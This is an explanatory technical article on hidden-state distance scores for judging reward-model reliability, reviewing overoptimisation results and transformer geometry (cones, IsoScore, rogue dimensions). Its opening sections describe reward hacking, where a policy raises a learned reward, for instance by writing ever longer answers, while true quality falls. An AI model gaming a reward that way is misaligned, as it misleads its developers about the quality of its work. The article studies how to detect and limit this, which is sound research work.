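# How the uneven geometry of transformer hidden states distorts distance scores for reward models

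## Why would the distance between hidden states say anything about a reward?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response a single number, the reward, as an estimate of how much people would like it. Developers train it on human preferences between pairs of responses, then use it to train a language model to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The reward can be badly wrong for responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Engineers can check for such responses using the hidden state, a long vector that the network computes before it produces the reward. The check takes little compute and measures how far this vector is from the vectors of familiar responses. If the distance is large, the response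 is probably unlike the training data, so the reward is less trustworthy.

The check works only if distance increases with unfamiliarity. In transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, hidden states lie in a narrow cone of directions, a few coordinates affect distance more than all the others, and some points are near neighbours of very many others. Any of these can change which responses look unfamiliar.

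### From a response to a reward

A transformer splits the prompt and the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers then revises each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector that a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. A reward model usually uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token, because it can include information from the whole prompt and response. This vector typically has thousands of coordinates.

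The step from this vector to the reward is short. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual construction: developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and add one linear layer on top of the final transformer block. That layer is the reward head. If *h* is the hidden state and *w* the head's list of weights, the reward is

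r = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts the two rewards into a probability that the first response wins:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. The output also includes no measure of uncertainty, so a reward of 4 looks the same whether the network was trained on thousands of similar responses or none. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this criticism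 of reward models that output a single number.

### Overoptimisation

The policy is the language model that developers train against the reward. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when optimising against a learned reward raises that reward while the real quality of the responses falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, and treated its "gold" reward as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels and then optimised against the smaller models in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Under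 both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, a measure of how differently the two assign probability to responses. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, a real advance prediction.

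The same rise and fall occurs on tasks with checkable answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied best-of-n sampling to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. For the limit to keep rising with K, M has to grow exponentially with K. In the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward followed the predicted √log M closely, although log M fitted almost as well for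 the smallest reward model.

### Why an unfamiliar response is a risk

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. They argue for this explanation from the shape of the curve. If the learned reward were the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, selection would favor some responses because of their noise, and the true reward would rise less than the learned reward. But it would still rise, so the fall must have another cause. The distinction matters for distance scores because this kind of noise also affects familiar responses, where a distance score cannot detect it.

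A second argument looks at the reward head. According to Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the layers below the head learn from huge amounts of general text, so their hidden states remain informative on new material. The head learns only from the preference data. Let w* be the head that would give the true reward and w the one that training found. The error on a response is then (w* − w) · h, plus whatever a linear head cannot capture. Where the training hidden states cover a direction well, the data pin the weights down along it; where they hardly cover it, the error in w can be large, and a response that points that way picks it up. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound. They add up the products hhᵀ over all hidden states in the preference data, together with a small multiple of the identity matrix, call the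 sum M, and show that the error is at most

b √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h) + a constant

with high probability, where b depends on the preference data and on how much certainty one asks for. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real reward model the formula is a motivated guess.

As training changes the policy, its responses move outside the range of the reward model's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* treats this shift as inevitable.

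The bound limits how wrong a reward could be, but the actual error may be much smaller, so distance does not measure error. An excellent answer in a format that no annotator saw has an unusual hidden state but may still get a sensible reward. The opposite failure, a wrong reward at a small distance, is worse. With a linear head, two hidden states a distance t apart can differ in reward by at most t times the length of w, so nearby states get similar rewards even when the answers differ in quality. A proof with one wrong digit may have almost the same hidden state as the correct proof and therefore get nearly the same reward.

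A response close to a reward model's training data may still get an unreliable reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with different degrees of conservatism and measured how far their responses lay from the centre of the reward model's training data. The most conservative policy produced the closest responses, but three separately trained reward models disagreed most about them. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three policies and disagreement between reward models is only an indirect measure of error. Distance is at best a proxy for reliability, and experiments on reward models have to show whether it is useful.

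One practical advantage of a distance score is that it uses a hidden state the reward model already computes when producing its reward. The common alternative is an ensemble of several reward models, whose disagreement signals that a reward may be unreliable, but this requires training all of them and keeping them in memory.

### Distance and density scores

Every score below needs a reference set, the responses whose hidden states define what counts as familiar. Miao and colleagues use responses from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the preference data. The reference hidden states are h₁, …, hₙ, with mean μ and covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A candidate response has hidden state h.

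- Euclidean distance is √((h − μ)ᵀ(h − μ)). It is ordinary straight-line distance, with every coordinate counted in the same units.
- Cosine distance is 1 − (h · μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖), where ‖h‖ is the length of h. It compares the directions of the two vectors from the origin and ignores their lengths.
- Mahalanobis distance is √((h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)). It measures the deviation against the variation that the reference set shows in the same direction, so a small step counts for a lot where the reference responses barely vary.
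- The k-nearest-neighbour score is ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖, where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference point to h. It ignores the mean and asks for company nearby, which suits a reference set with several separate clusters.
- A density score is −log p(h), where p is a probability density fitted to the reference set. It is high where reference points are sparse.

The density can come from a single Gaussian. Then −log p(h) equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank all candidates identically. The density can also come from a kernel estimate, p(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(h − hᵢ), which averages small bumps K centred on each reference point. A kernel estimate behaves more like the nearest-neighbour score, since only reference points close to h contribute much.

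Cosine and Euclidean distance also work between two individual points, so an engineer can build a nearest-neighbour score on either of them.

Any of these can serve as a reliability score, a number meant to indicate how far to trust a reward. It can simply raise a flag. It can also enter the objective, as a penalised reward:

penalised reward = r − γs

Here s is the reliability score, which is high for unfamiliar responses, and γ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance as s. Yu and colleagues use a related measure, the squared error that a small network makes when it predicts the reward model's hidden state. With this score, GSM8K accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.1%.

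In RLHF, developers usually restrain the policy by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This penalty depends on the probabilities the policy gives to its tokens, not on the reward model's hidden state.

Theory gives a value for γ when the penalty comes from an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues show that if the uncertainty about a reward is Gaussian, the cautious reward is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, where β sets how strongly one guards against error. A distance is neither a variance nor in units of reward, so no such formula gives a value for γ, and anyone using the distance penalty has to tune it.

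### A worked example

Take a hidden state with only three coordinates. The reference mean is (50, 0, 0), the standard deviations are 5, 1 and 0.1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis distance then simplifies: divide each deviation by its standard deviation, square, add up and take the root. Three candidates have these distances from the mean:

| Candidate | Hidden state | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
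|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (60, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (50, 0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.00013 | 8 |
| C | (50, 3, 0) | 3 | 0.0018 | 3 |

A is farthest from the mean by Euclidean distance, C by cosine distance, and B by Mahalanobis distance. A is 10 units from the mean, but along a coordinate with a standard deviation of 5. Its cosine distance is zero because it lies on the same ray from the origin as the mean. B is less than one unit from the mean, but along a coordinate that varies so little that this is eight standard deviations. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for A and 32 for B, so a Gaussian density is e³⁰ times as high at A as at B.

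Because the distances disagree, the penalised rewards do too. Suppose all three candidates have a reward of 5 before the penalty and γ is 0.5. With the Euclidean penalty, the rewards become 0, 4.6 and 3.5, and best-of-three sampling picks B. With the Mahalanobis penalty, they become 4, 1 and 3.5, and it picks A. The cosine penalty lowers each reward by less than 0.001.

The distances cannot show which of the three rewards is wrong, because the reward head is not used to compute them. If the head's weights are (0, 1, 0), A and B get exactly the reward of the mean response, however far they are from the mean. For B, this is harmless if the third coordinate tracks punctuation, but a serious error if it tracks whether a piece of code runs.

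The example also shows the three defects on a small scale. Every vector has a first coordinate near 50 and small values elsewhere, so all of them point in almost the same direction from the origin. This crowding is called the cone, and it means cosine distances differ only in the third and fourth decimal places. The first coordinate is a rogue dimension because it accounts for 25 of the 26.01 units of total variance, so Euclidean distance mostly measures that coordinate. A hub is a point that is a near neighbour of very many others, and a reference response at exactly (50, 0, 0) would tend to be one. A hub can make a candidate seem close to familiar responses when it is close only to the hub.

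## How narrow is the cone that hidden states occupy?

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over directions. Researchers usually measure it by mean cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two hidden states averaged over many random pairs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an even (isotropic) spread gives a mean near 0. A mean near 1 indicates that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone.

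### What the mean cosine measures

A cosine depends only on direction, so replace each hidden state h by the unit vector u = h / ‖h‖. The cosine between two hidden states is then u · u′. For two independent draws, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

mean cosine = E[u · u′] = E[u] · E[u′] = ‖E[u]‖²

The mean cosine is therefore the squared length of the average unit vector. The more the unit vectors share a common direction, the less they cancel and the longer their average is. Sampling pairs is unnecessary, because one pass through the data is enough to compute the mean cosine over all pairs of different states. For n hidden states with average unit vector ū, it is exactly (n‖ū‖² − 1) / (n − 1).

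The simplest source of a cone is an offset that all the vectors share. Suppose each hidden state is a fixed vector m plus independent noise with variance s² in each of d coordinates. The noise averages out of the dot product between two states, which leaves ‖m‖². It does not average out of a state's own squared length, which is about ‖m‖² + d s². So

mean cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + d s²)

With d = 4096 and s = 1, the noise has a length of about 64. An offset of length 64 gives a mean cosine of 0.5, and one of length 192 gives 0.9. These offsets can look modest in any single coordinate because an offset of length 64, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, is only 1 per coordinate, equal to the standard deviation.

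The cone can be wider than the word "cone" suggests. In this model, the cosine of the angle between a typical hidden state and the offset is the square root of the mean cosine. A mean cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45°, 0.9 to 18° and 0.99 to 6°.

The effect on a cosine score is mostly compression. Write ρ for the mean cosine, and c for the cosine between two responses once the shared offset is gone. If both deviations have the typical length and are perpendicular to m, the ordinary cosine is

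ρ + (1 − ρ)c

With ρ = 0.99, an unrelated pair (c = 0) has a cosine of 0.99 and a closely related pair (c = 0.8) has one of 0.998. The pairs stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink by a factor of 100. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as flagging every response whose cosine with the reference mean is below 0.9, could work for one reward model and never flag anything in another.

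When deviations differ in length, cosine distance in a very narrow cone is nearly the squared Euclidean distance perpendicular to the cone's axis, divided by 2‖m‖². Candidate C in the earlier worked example lies 3 units off an axis of length 50, which gives the 9 / 5000 = 0.0018 in its row. So in a narrow cone, cosine distance shares Euclidean distance's weakness of giving the most weight to coordinates with large variance.

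The offset does not change Euclidean distance, because (m + a) − (m + b) = a − b. It cancels from reward differences in the same way, so training on preference pairs does not directly penalize an offset left over from pretraining.

### Measurements from 2019 to 2026

The debate over hidden states began with *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which examined BERT and GPT-2, both 12-layer transformers, and ELMo, an older recurrent network. Ethayarajh took text from a collection of sentence-similarity tasks and computed each layer's mean cosine from 1,000 randomly drawn word occurrences. The mean was near 0 only in ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It also tended to rise with depth in BERT and ELMo, though it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last.

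The offset formula gives an offset only 1.2 times as long as the typical deviation for a mean cosine of 0.6, but many times as long for a mean close to 1. Ethayarajh found the narrowest cones near the layer that reward heads read, and also found that two occurrences of the same word have more similar hidden states than two different words. The last token is often the same end marker in every response, so the cone at that position is probably narrower still.

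Because hidden states occupy a cone, Ethayarajh subtracts a layer's mean cosine between random pairs from every similarity before interpreting it. Two hidden states with a cosine of 0.95 are very similar if random pairs average 0, but unusually different if random pairs average 0.99.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, measured GPT-2 and BERT again with 250,000 pairs per layer and found much lower mean cosines than earlier studies had. They attributed the difference to sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the mean of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most 0.032, far too small to turn a low mean into one near 1. Ethayarajh used different text and an early version of the software library, and either is a more likely cause. The exact value of the often-cited figure for GPT-2's last layer therefore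 remains uncertain.

A more recent measurement uses one vector per text, as a reward model does. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested RoBERTa-base, a transformer encoder with 125 million parameters, on 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark with human similarity ratings. The mean cosine between paired sentences was 0.9985 for the hidden state at a special first token that summarizes the sentence, and 0.9839 for the average over all tokens. Many STS-B pairs have related meanings, which raises the mean, but probably not by much. Even if the typical pair had c = 0.8, random pairs would average 0.9925 at the first token and 0.92 for the token averages.

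Cosine distance can still be useful when the mean cosine is 0.98. The cosines were nearly equal, but their rank correlation with the human ratings of the sentence pairs was 0.65 for token-averaged vectors and 0.53 for first-token vectors.

The paper's figures may be unreliable, though. For token-averaged vectors from Mamba-130M, a recurrent model, Wagh and Singh report a mean of 0.9966 on STS-B and 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences. The related meanings of STS-B pairs can't explain the gap, because the typical pair would need c = 0.994. Either the two procedures differed in some other way or one of the numbers is wrong.

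The broadest comparison of large current models is in *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, May 2026), a single-author preprint that covers six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. It measured their input embedding tables, which hold one fixed vector per vocabulary token. These vectors enter the first layer before the network has processed any context, so they are not the kind of hidden states that a reward head takes as input.

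| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Five of the six tables have a mean cosine of 0.13 or less, so their token vectors hardly form a cone. Shravan nevertheless calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2, because its mean vector is so long. This comparison ignores how far the tokens spread around their mean, and a cone is narrow only when the mean vector is long relative to that spread. GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector has length 21.99, but its mean cosine is only 0.05, so by the offset formula its token vectors are long and lie almost 100 units from their mean. SmolLM2's mean vector is a tenth as long, but its tokens lie only about 2.4 units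 from their mean, so its cone is much narrower.

In all three of Ethayarajh's models, almost every later layer had a higher mean cosine than the input layer, so a low value at the input does not predict a low value at the output. None of these studies measured a reward model, and the values vary widely between models, so anyone using a cosine score should compute ρ for their own reward model.

### Where the offset comes from

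The oldest explanation for the crowding of vectors concerns rare words. Jun Gao, Di He and colleagues (2019; not the Gao who measured overoptimisation) called this crowding the representation degeneration problem. According to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), they blamed mainly the language-modelling objective and weight tying, which uses one table for both the input and output vectors of tokens.

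The mechanism follows from the training rule. A language model scores token i by the dot product of its output vector vᵢ with the hidden state h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. With learning rate η, a training step changes vᵢ by

- η(1 − pᵢ)h if token i really came next,
- −ηpᵢh if another token did.

A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly all its updates push its vector away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share an average direction, the vectors of rare tokens all drift the opposite way. Under weight tying, these vectors are also the network's input embeddings, so the first layer's input contains the same drift.

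Token frequency affects modern embedding tables. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed each token's vector through the later checkpoints of training and measured how far it strayed from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and +0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's masked-word objective and balanced sampling of languages weaken the effect. These results are consistent with a role for frequency, but they don't show that rare tokens create the cone in the last layer, because how much a token's vector moves doesn't determine which direction it points.

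Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-token explanation more directly by looking at models with few if any rare tokens. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have a tiny vocabulary in which hardly anything is rare, but they still had high mean cosines in at least one layer. Their mean cosines also seemed to be higher than those of character-based models that predict words or word pieces. Speech transformers had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. This is good evidence that a cone can form without rare tokens.

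Godey and colleagues propose self-attention as the cause instead. Self-attention is the operation by which a transformer lets each token draw on the others. Every token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product between one token's query and another's key decides how much the first draws on the second. Large dot products make attention sharp, so that it concentrates on a few tokens. The dot products grow in size if the average query and the average key move along the same line, in the same or opposite directions. A shared offset in the hidden states produces such averages because queries and keys are linear functions of the hidden states.

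The paper supports this with two experiments. In the first, Godey and colleagues gave a single untrained transformer block random token vectors, with the same offset vector added to each. As they lengthened the offset, attention became sharper. At every length, the block's outputs also had a slightly higher mean cosine than its inputs. In the second, they followed a BERT model through training and saw the average queries and keys align while attention sharpened. The experiments show that offset and sharpness occur together but don't establish which causes the other, and in the untrained block the effect was small for small offsets.

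Godey and colleagues also tested whether the length of the average hidden state rises with the mean cosine across a model's layers. They found no significant correlation for some models, including GPT-2 and two speech models. Hidden states with a high mean cosine must still share a common drift, since by the identity above their average unit vector must be long. But a layer can have a long average hidden state merely because all its hidden states are long, as in the GPT-OSS table, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence against a common drift.

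Calling the cone inherent to self-attention is too strong. Godey and colleagues found that one vision transformer, MiT, has nearly isotropic hidden states and that another, ViT, has low mean cosines in all layers. In *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia language models also have isotropic embedding spaces, which they link to the models' final layer normalisation. This is the last rescaling step before the output, and its learned settings had made the spread more even. Self-attention is therefore neither sufficient for a cone nor necessary, since ELMo and Mamba have cones without it.

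The Pythia result matters for reward models because the hidden state before the final normalisation can have a very different mean cosine from the one after it. The reward head usually takes the normalised state as input, so that is the vector to measure.

### An offset is not the same as unequal variance

A mean cosine near 0 does not guarantee an even spread. Points in two dimensions with mean zero, a variance of 75 along one axis and 1 along the other form a thin streak through the origin. Half of them point one way along the streak and half the other way, so the cosines between them average to 0, as they would for a round cloud. Rudman and colleagues use this example to argue against measuring isotropy with the mean cosine. They define a distribution as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its mean lies.

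Their alternative, IsoScore, measures only the variances. It starts with principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and records the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the new axes. It scales this list of variances to length √d and measures its distance from a list of ones, which is what a perfectly even spread would give. It then converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to

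k = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

Here k is an effective number of directions. If j variances are equal and the rest are zero, k equals j. For the streak, k is 1.03 out of 2 and the IsoScore is 0.03.

Mean cosine and IsoScore can disagree completely. Isotropic noise with unit variance in 4,096 dimensions, offset from the origin by a distance of 192, has a mean cosine of 0.9 and an IsoScore of 1. The reference set in the earlier worked example has both an offset mean and uneven variance, with a mean cosine of 0.9996 and an IsoScore of 0.04. Subtracting its mean would reduce the mean cosine to 0 but leave the IsoScore unchanged.

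Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 on Wikipedia text in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. These models have 768 coordinates, so 0.18 corresponds to at most 139 effective directions. GPT and GPT-2 had close to one effective direction. The scores did not fall noticeably with depth, whereas mean cosines generally rise. Both can happen if the offset grows relative to the spread in deeper layers, while the variance stays divided among directions in roughly the same proportions.

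Rudman and colleagues conclude that hidden states do not necessarily lie in a narrow cone. Part of this disagreement is about the definition of isotropy, which in their version ignores the offset. That is right for Euclidean distance, where the offset cancels, but the offset matters a great deal for cosine distance, and a high mean cosine does mean a cone around the origin. ρ is therefore best used to show how far cosine distances are compressed, and IsoScore to show whether a few directions supply most of the Euclidean distance. In GPT-2, the compression and the concentration in a few directions may have partly the same source, since the average hidden state has coordinates as large as 198 and a few such coordinates can dominate both measures.

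IsoScore also needs a lot of data, and a low score from a small reference set may only reflect the set's size. Rudman and colleagues had millions of tokens in 768 dimensions, but a reward model's reference set may have a few thousand responses in 4,096. With n samples from a perfectly even Gaussian, k is about 1 / (1/d + 1/n) instead of d. For 1,000 responses in 4,096 dimensions, k is about 804, which gives an IsoScore of about 0.2 even though the Gaussian is perfectly even.

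### Round clusters inside a narrow cone

Both measures describe a whole set of hidden states, and a set can be uneven overall even when each small region of it is even. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) accept that most vectors fall in a narrow cone, but they find isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces inside it and argue that isotropy exists at that smaller scale.

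For example, half of the hidden states could lie around a point 64 units from the origin and the other half around the opposite point, with independent noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Two states from the same cluster would have a cosine of about 0.5 and two from opposite clusters about −0.5, so the mean cosine would be 0. The variance would be 4,097 along the line between the clusters and 1 in every other direction, which gives k ≈ 4 and an IsoScore below 0.001. Each cluster alone, however, would have equal variance in every direction and an IsoScore of 1. A reference set that mixes code, arithmetic and conversation could have a similar structure with more clusters.

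Whether real clusters are round depends on the model and the measure. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) divided hidden states into clusters, moved each cluster's mean to zero and measured the result without using cosines. BERT and RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that their use of cosine similarity may explain the difference, which is plausible because a long, thin cluster centred on zero also has a mean cosine of 0. The GPT-2 result is the worrying one for a nearest-neighbour score, because it means that even distances within a cluster depend mostly on a few directions. GPT-2 is also the only one of the three that generates text from left to right, like the language models that most current reward models are built on.

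Some unevenness is useful. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that hidden states can't be evenly spread, as measured by IsoScore, if they form clusters. Even spread therefore conflicts with linear classification, which works best when the classes are far apart. The conflict is clearest with few clusters, because j tight clusters can spread their variance over at most j − 1 directions. A reward head is also a linear map, so it needs hidden states that vary along its weight vector w to tell good responses from bad ones. A reward model that separates them strongly will have extra variance in that direction, and evening out the variance across all directions would shrink the differences that determine the reward.

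This may help to explain why *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) found no consistent improvement across models and tasks when it tried several methods that force transformers towards isotropy. The paper's explanation is that the hidden states were already locally isotropic, so the models had nothing to gain. Repairing the geometry could still help distance scores. When a network trains on a task, its later layers can learn to compensate for an offset or an oversized direction, but a distance formula has no trained part that could do so.

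## Why do a few coordinates dominate the comparison?

Cosine and Euclidean distance both sum over coordinates and weight them all equally. A coordinate with values in the hundreds can therefore outweigh hundreds of coordinates with values near 1, whatever it encodes. Many transformers have a few of these large coordinates, called rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much they affect the comparison between two hidden states.

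### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine between hidden states h and h′ is a sum over the d coordinates:

cos(h, h′) = Σᵢ hᵢh′ᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel treat each term of the cosine as the contribution of one coordinate and average it over many random pairs. These averages add up to the mean cosine. For independent pairs, coordinate i contributes E[uᵢ]² on average, where u is the hidden state divided by its length. This is large only if the mean of uᵢ is far from zero. It is never negative, so no coordinate can offset another's contribution to the mean cosine.

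The experiment used 500,000 random pairs drawn from 85,000 tokens of random English Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128 tokens. The models were GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in shuffled order. All four have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the mean cosine.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Largest share | Second largest | Third largest |
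|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In XLNet's layer 11, one coordinate supplies 99.6% of the mean cosine, which is 0.981. By the formula above, that coordinate averages √(0.996 × 0.981) ≈ 0.99 in the unit-length hidden states, so a typical hidden state points within about 9° of a single coordinate axis. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, the mean cosine was only about 0.1, and no coordinate supplied more than 11% of it.

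When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine, it fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They conclude that a few coordinates cause the cone and that it is not a property of the whole space. That is mostly right for these four models, although at a mean cosine of 0.25 the vectors still share an offset more than half as long as their typical deviation from it.

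### Removing the largest coordinates

A coordinate can raise every cosine without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions also affect the pattern of similarities. They computed the cosine of every pair, deleted the k coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and squared the correlation between the two lists. An r² near 1 means the deleted coordinates had little effect on the pattern, while an r² near 0 means the original cosines carry almost no information about similarity in the remaining coordinates.

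After one coordinate was deleted, the other 767 together explained less than 5% of the variation in cosine similarity in BERT's layer 11 (r² = 0.046) and XLNet's layer 12 (r² = 0.028). Deleting one coordinate left an r² of 0.998 in Word2Vec and 0.999 in the input layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet.

In GPT-2's last layer, the largest contributor supplies 76% of the mean cosine, but deleting it leaves an r² of 0.819. Deleting the next two as well, which together supply only 21%, lowers r² to 0.232. The coordinate that contributes most to the mean cosine therefore has less effect on which tokens look alike than the next two have together.

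The paper also gives results for k = 5, but they match the k = 3 results to three decimals in every layer of every transformer. This is probably a mistake in the code or the table, so only the results for one and three coordinates are worth using.

### A large mean and a large variance

A coordinate with the same value m in every hidden state compresses the cosines into a narrower range. It leaves the order of the pairs unchanged if the remaining parts of the hidden states all have the same length, but the order can change if the lengths differ. For example, if m = 10 and the remaining parts are perpendicular within each of two pairs, the cosine is 0.96 for the pair whose parts have length 2 and 0.80 for the pair whose parts have length 5. Without the constant coordinate, both cosines would be 0. A low r² for cosine therefore doesn't prove that the deleted coordinate varies.

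A coordinate with mean zero and a large variance has the opposite effect. It adds nothing to the mean cosine, but it directly reorders neighbours, because two hidden states look alike when they have the same sign there and unlike when they have opposite signs.

Euclidean distance depends only on the variance, since shared offsets cancel. Coordinate i adds (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)² to the squared distance, which averages 2σᵢ², where σᵢ is the coordinate's standard deviation. The ranking of pairs depends on how much this term varies from pair to pair. For independent Gaussian coordinates, its variance is 8σᵢ⁴, and deleting coordinate 1 leaves squared distances with

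r² = 1 − σ₁⁴ / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)

Because of the fourth powers, a coordinate can control the ranking while contributing very little to the distance. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, one with a standard deviation 8 times that of the others contributes only 1.5% of the average squared distance but half of the variation in that distance. At 16 times, it contributes 6% of the average and 94% of the variation. An engineer who checks only the average share would miss the problem. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes the rest of the distance vary more, so a rogue dimension needs a larger standard deviation than in this example to have the same effect.

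Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the deletion test with Euclidean distance, this time deleting the coordinates with the largest variance. These are the r² values for both measures:

| Model and layer | Cosine, 1 deleted | Cosine, 3 deleted | Euclidean, 1 deleted | Euclidean, 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
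| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |

In BERT's last layer, one coordinate dominates cosine similarity but none dominates Euclidean distance, as expected of a coordinate with a large mean and a modest variance. In GPT-2's last layer, a few coordinates dominate both measures. Centring would help BERT more than GPT-2 because it removes means but does not change variances.

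Deleting coordinates one at a time can fail to show their combined effect. In GPT-2's layer 9, deleting the highest-variance coordinate changes almost nothing, but deleting three coordinates destroys the pattern completely. This is probably because the three take large values on the same tokens, so any two of them preserve the pattern when the third is gone.

The paper's Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to its cosine figures, which again looks like an error. Its statement that Euclidean distance in XLNet amounts to a single coordinate is based on those figures, but may still be true. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. If the top coordinate's standard deviation were only 12% of its mean, that coordinate would supply half of the average squared distance and nearly all of the variation in squared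 distance.

### What rogue dimensions do in the network

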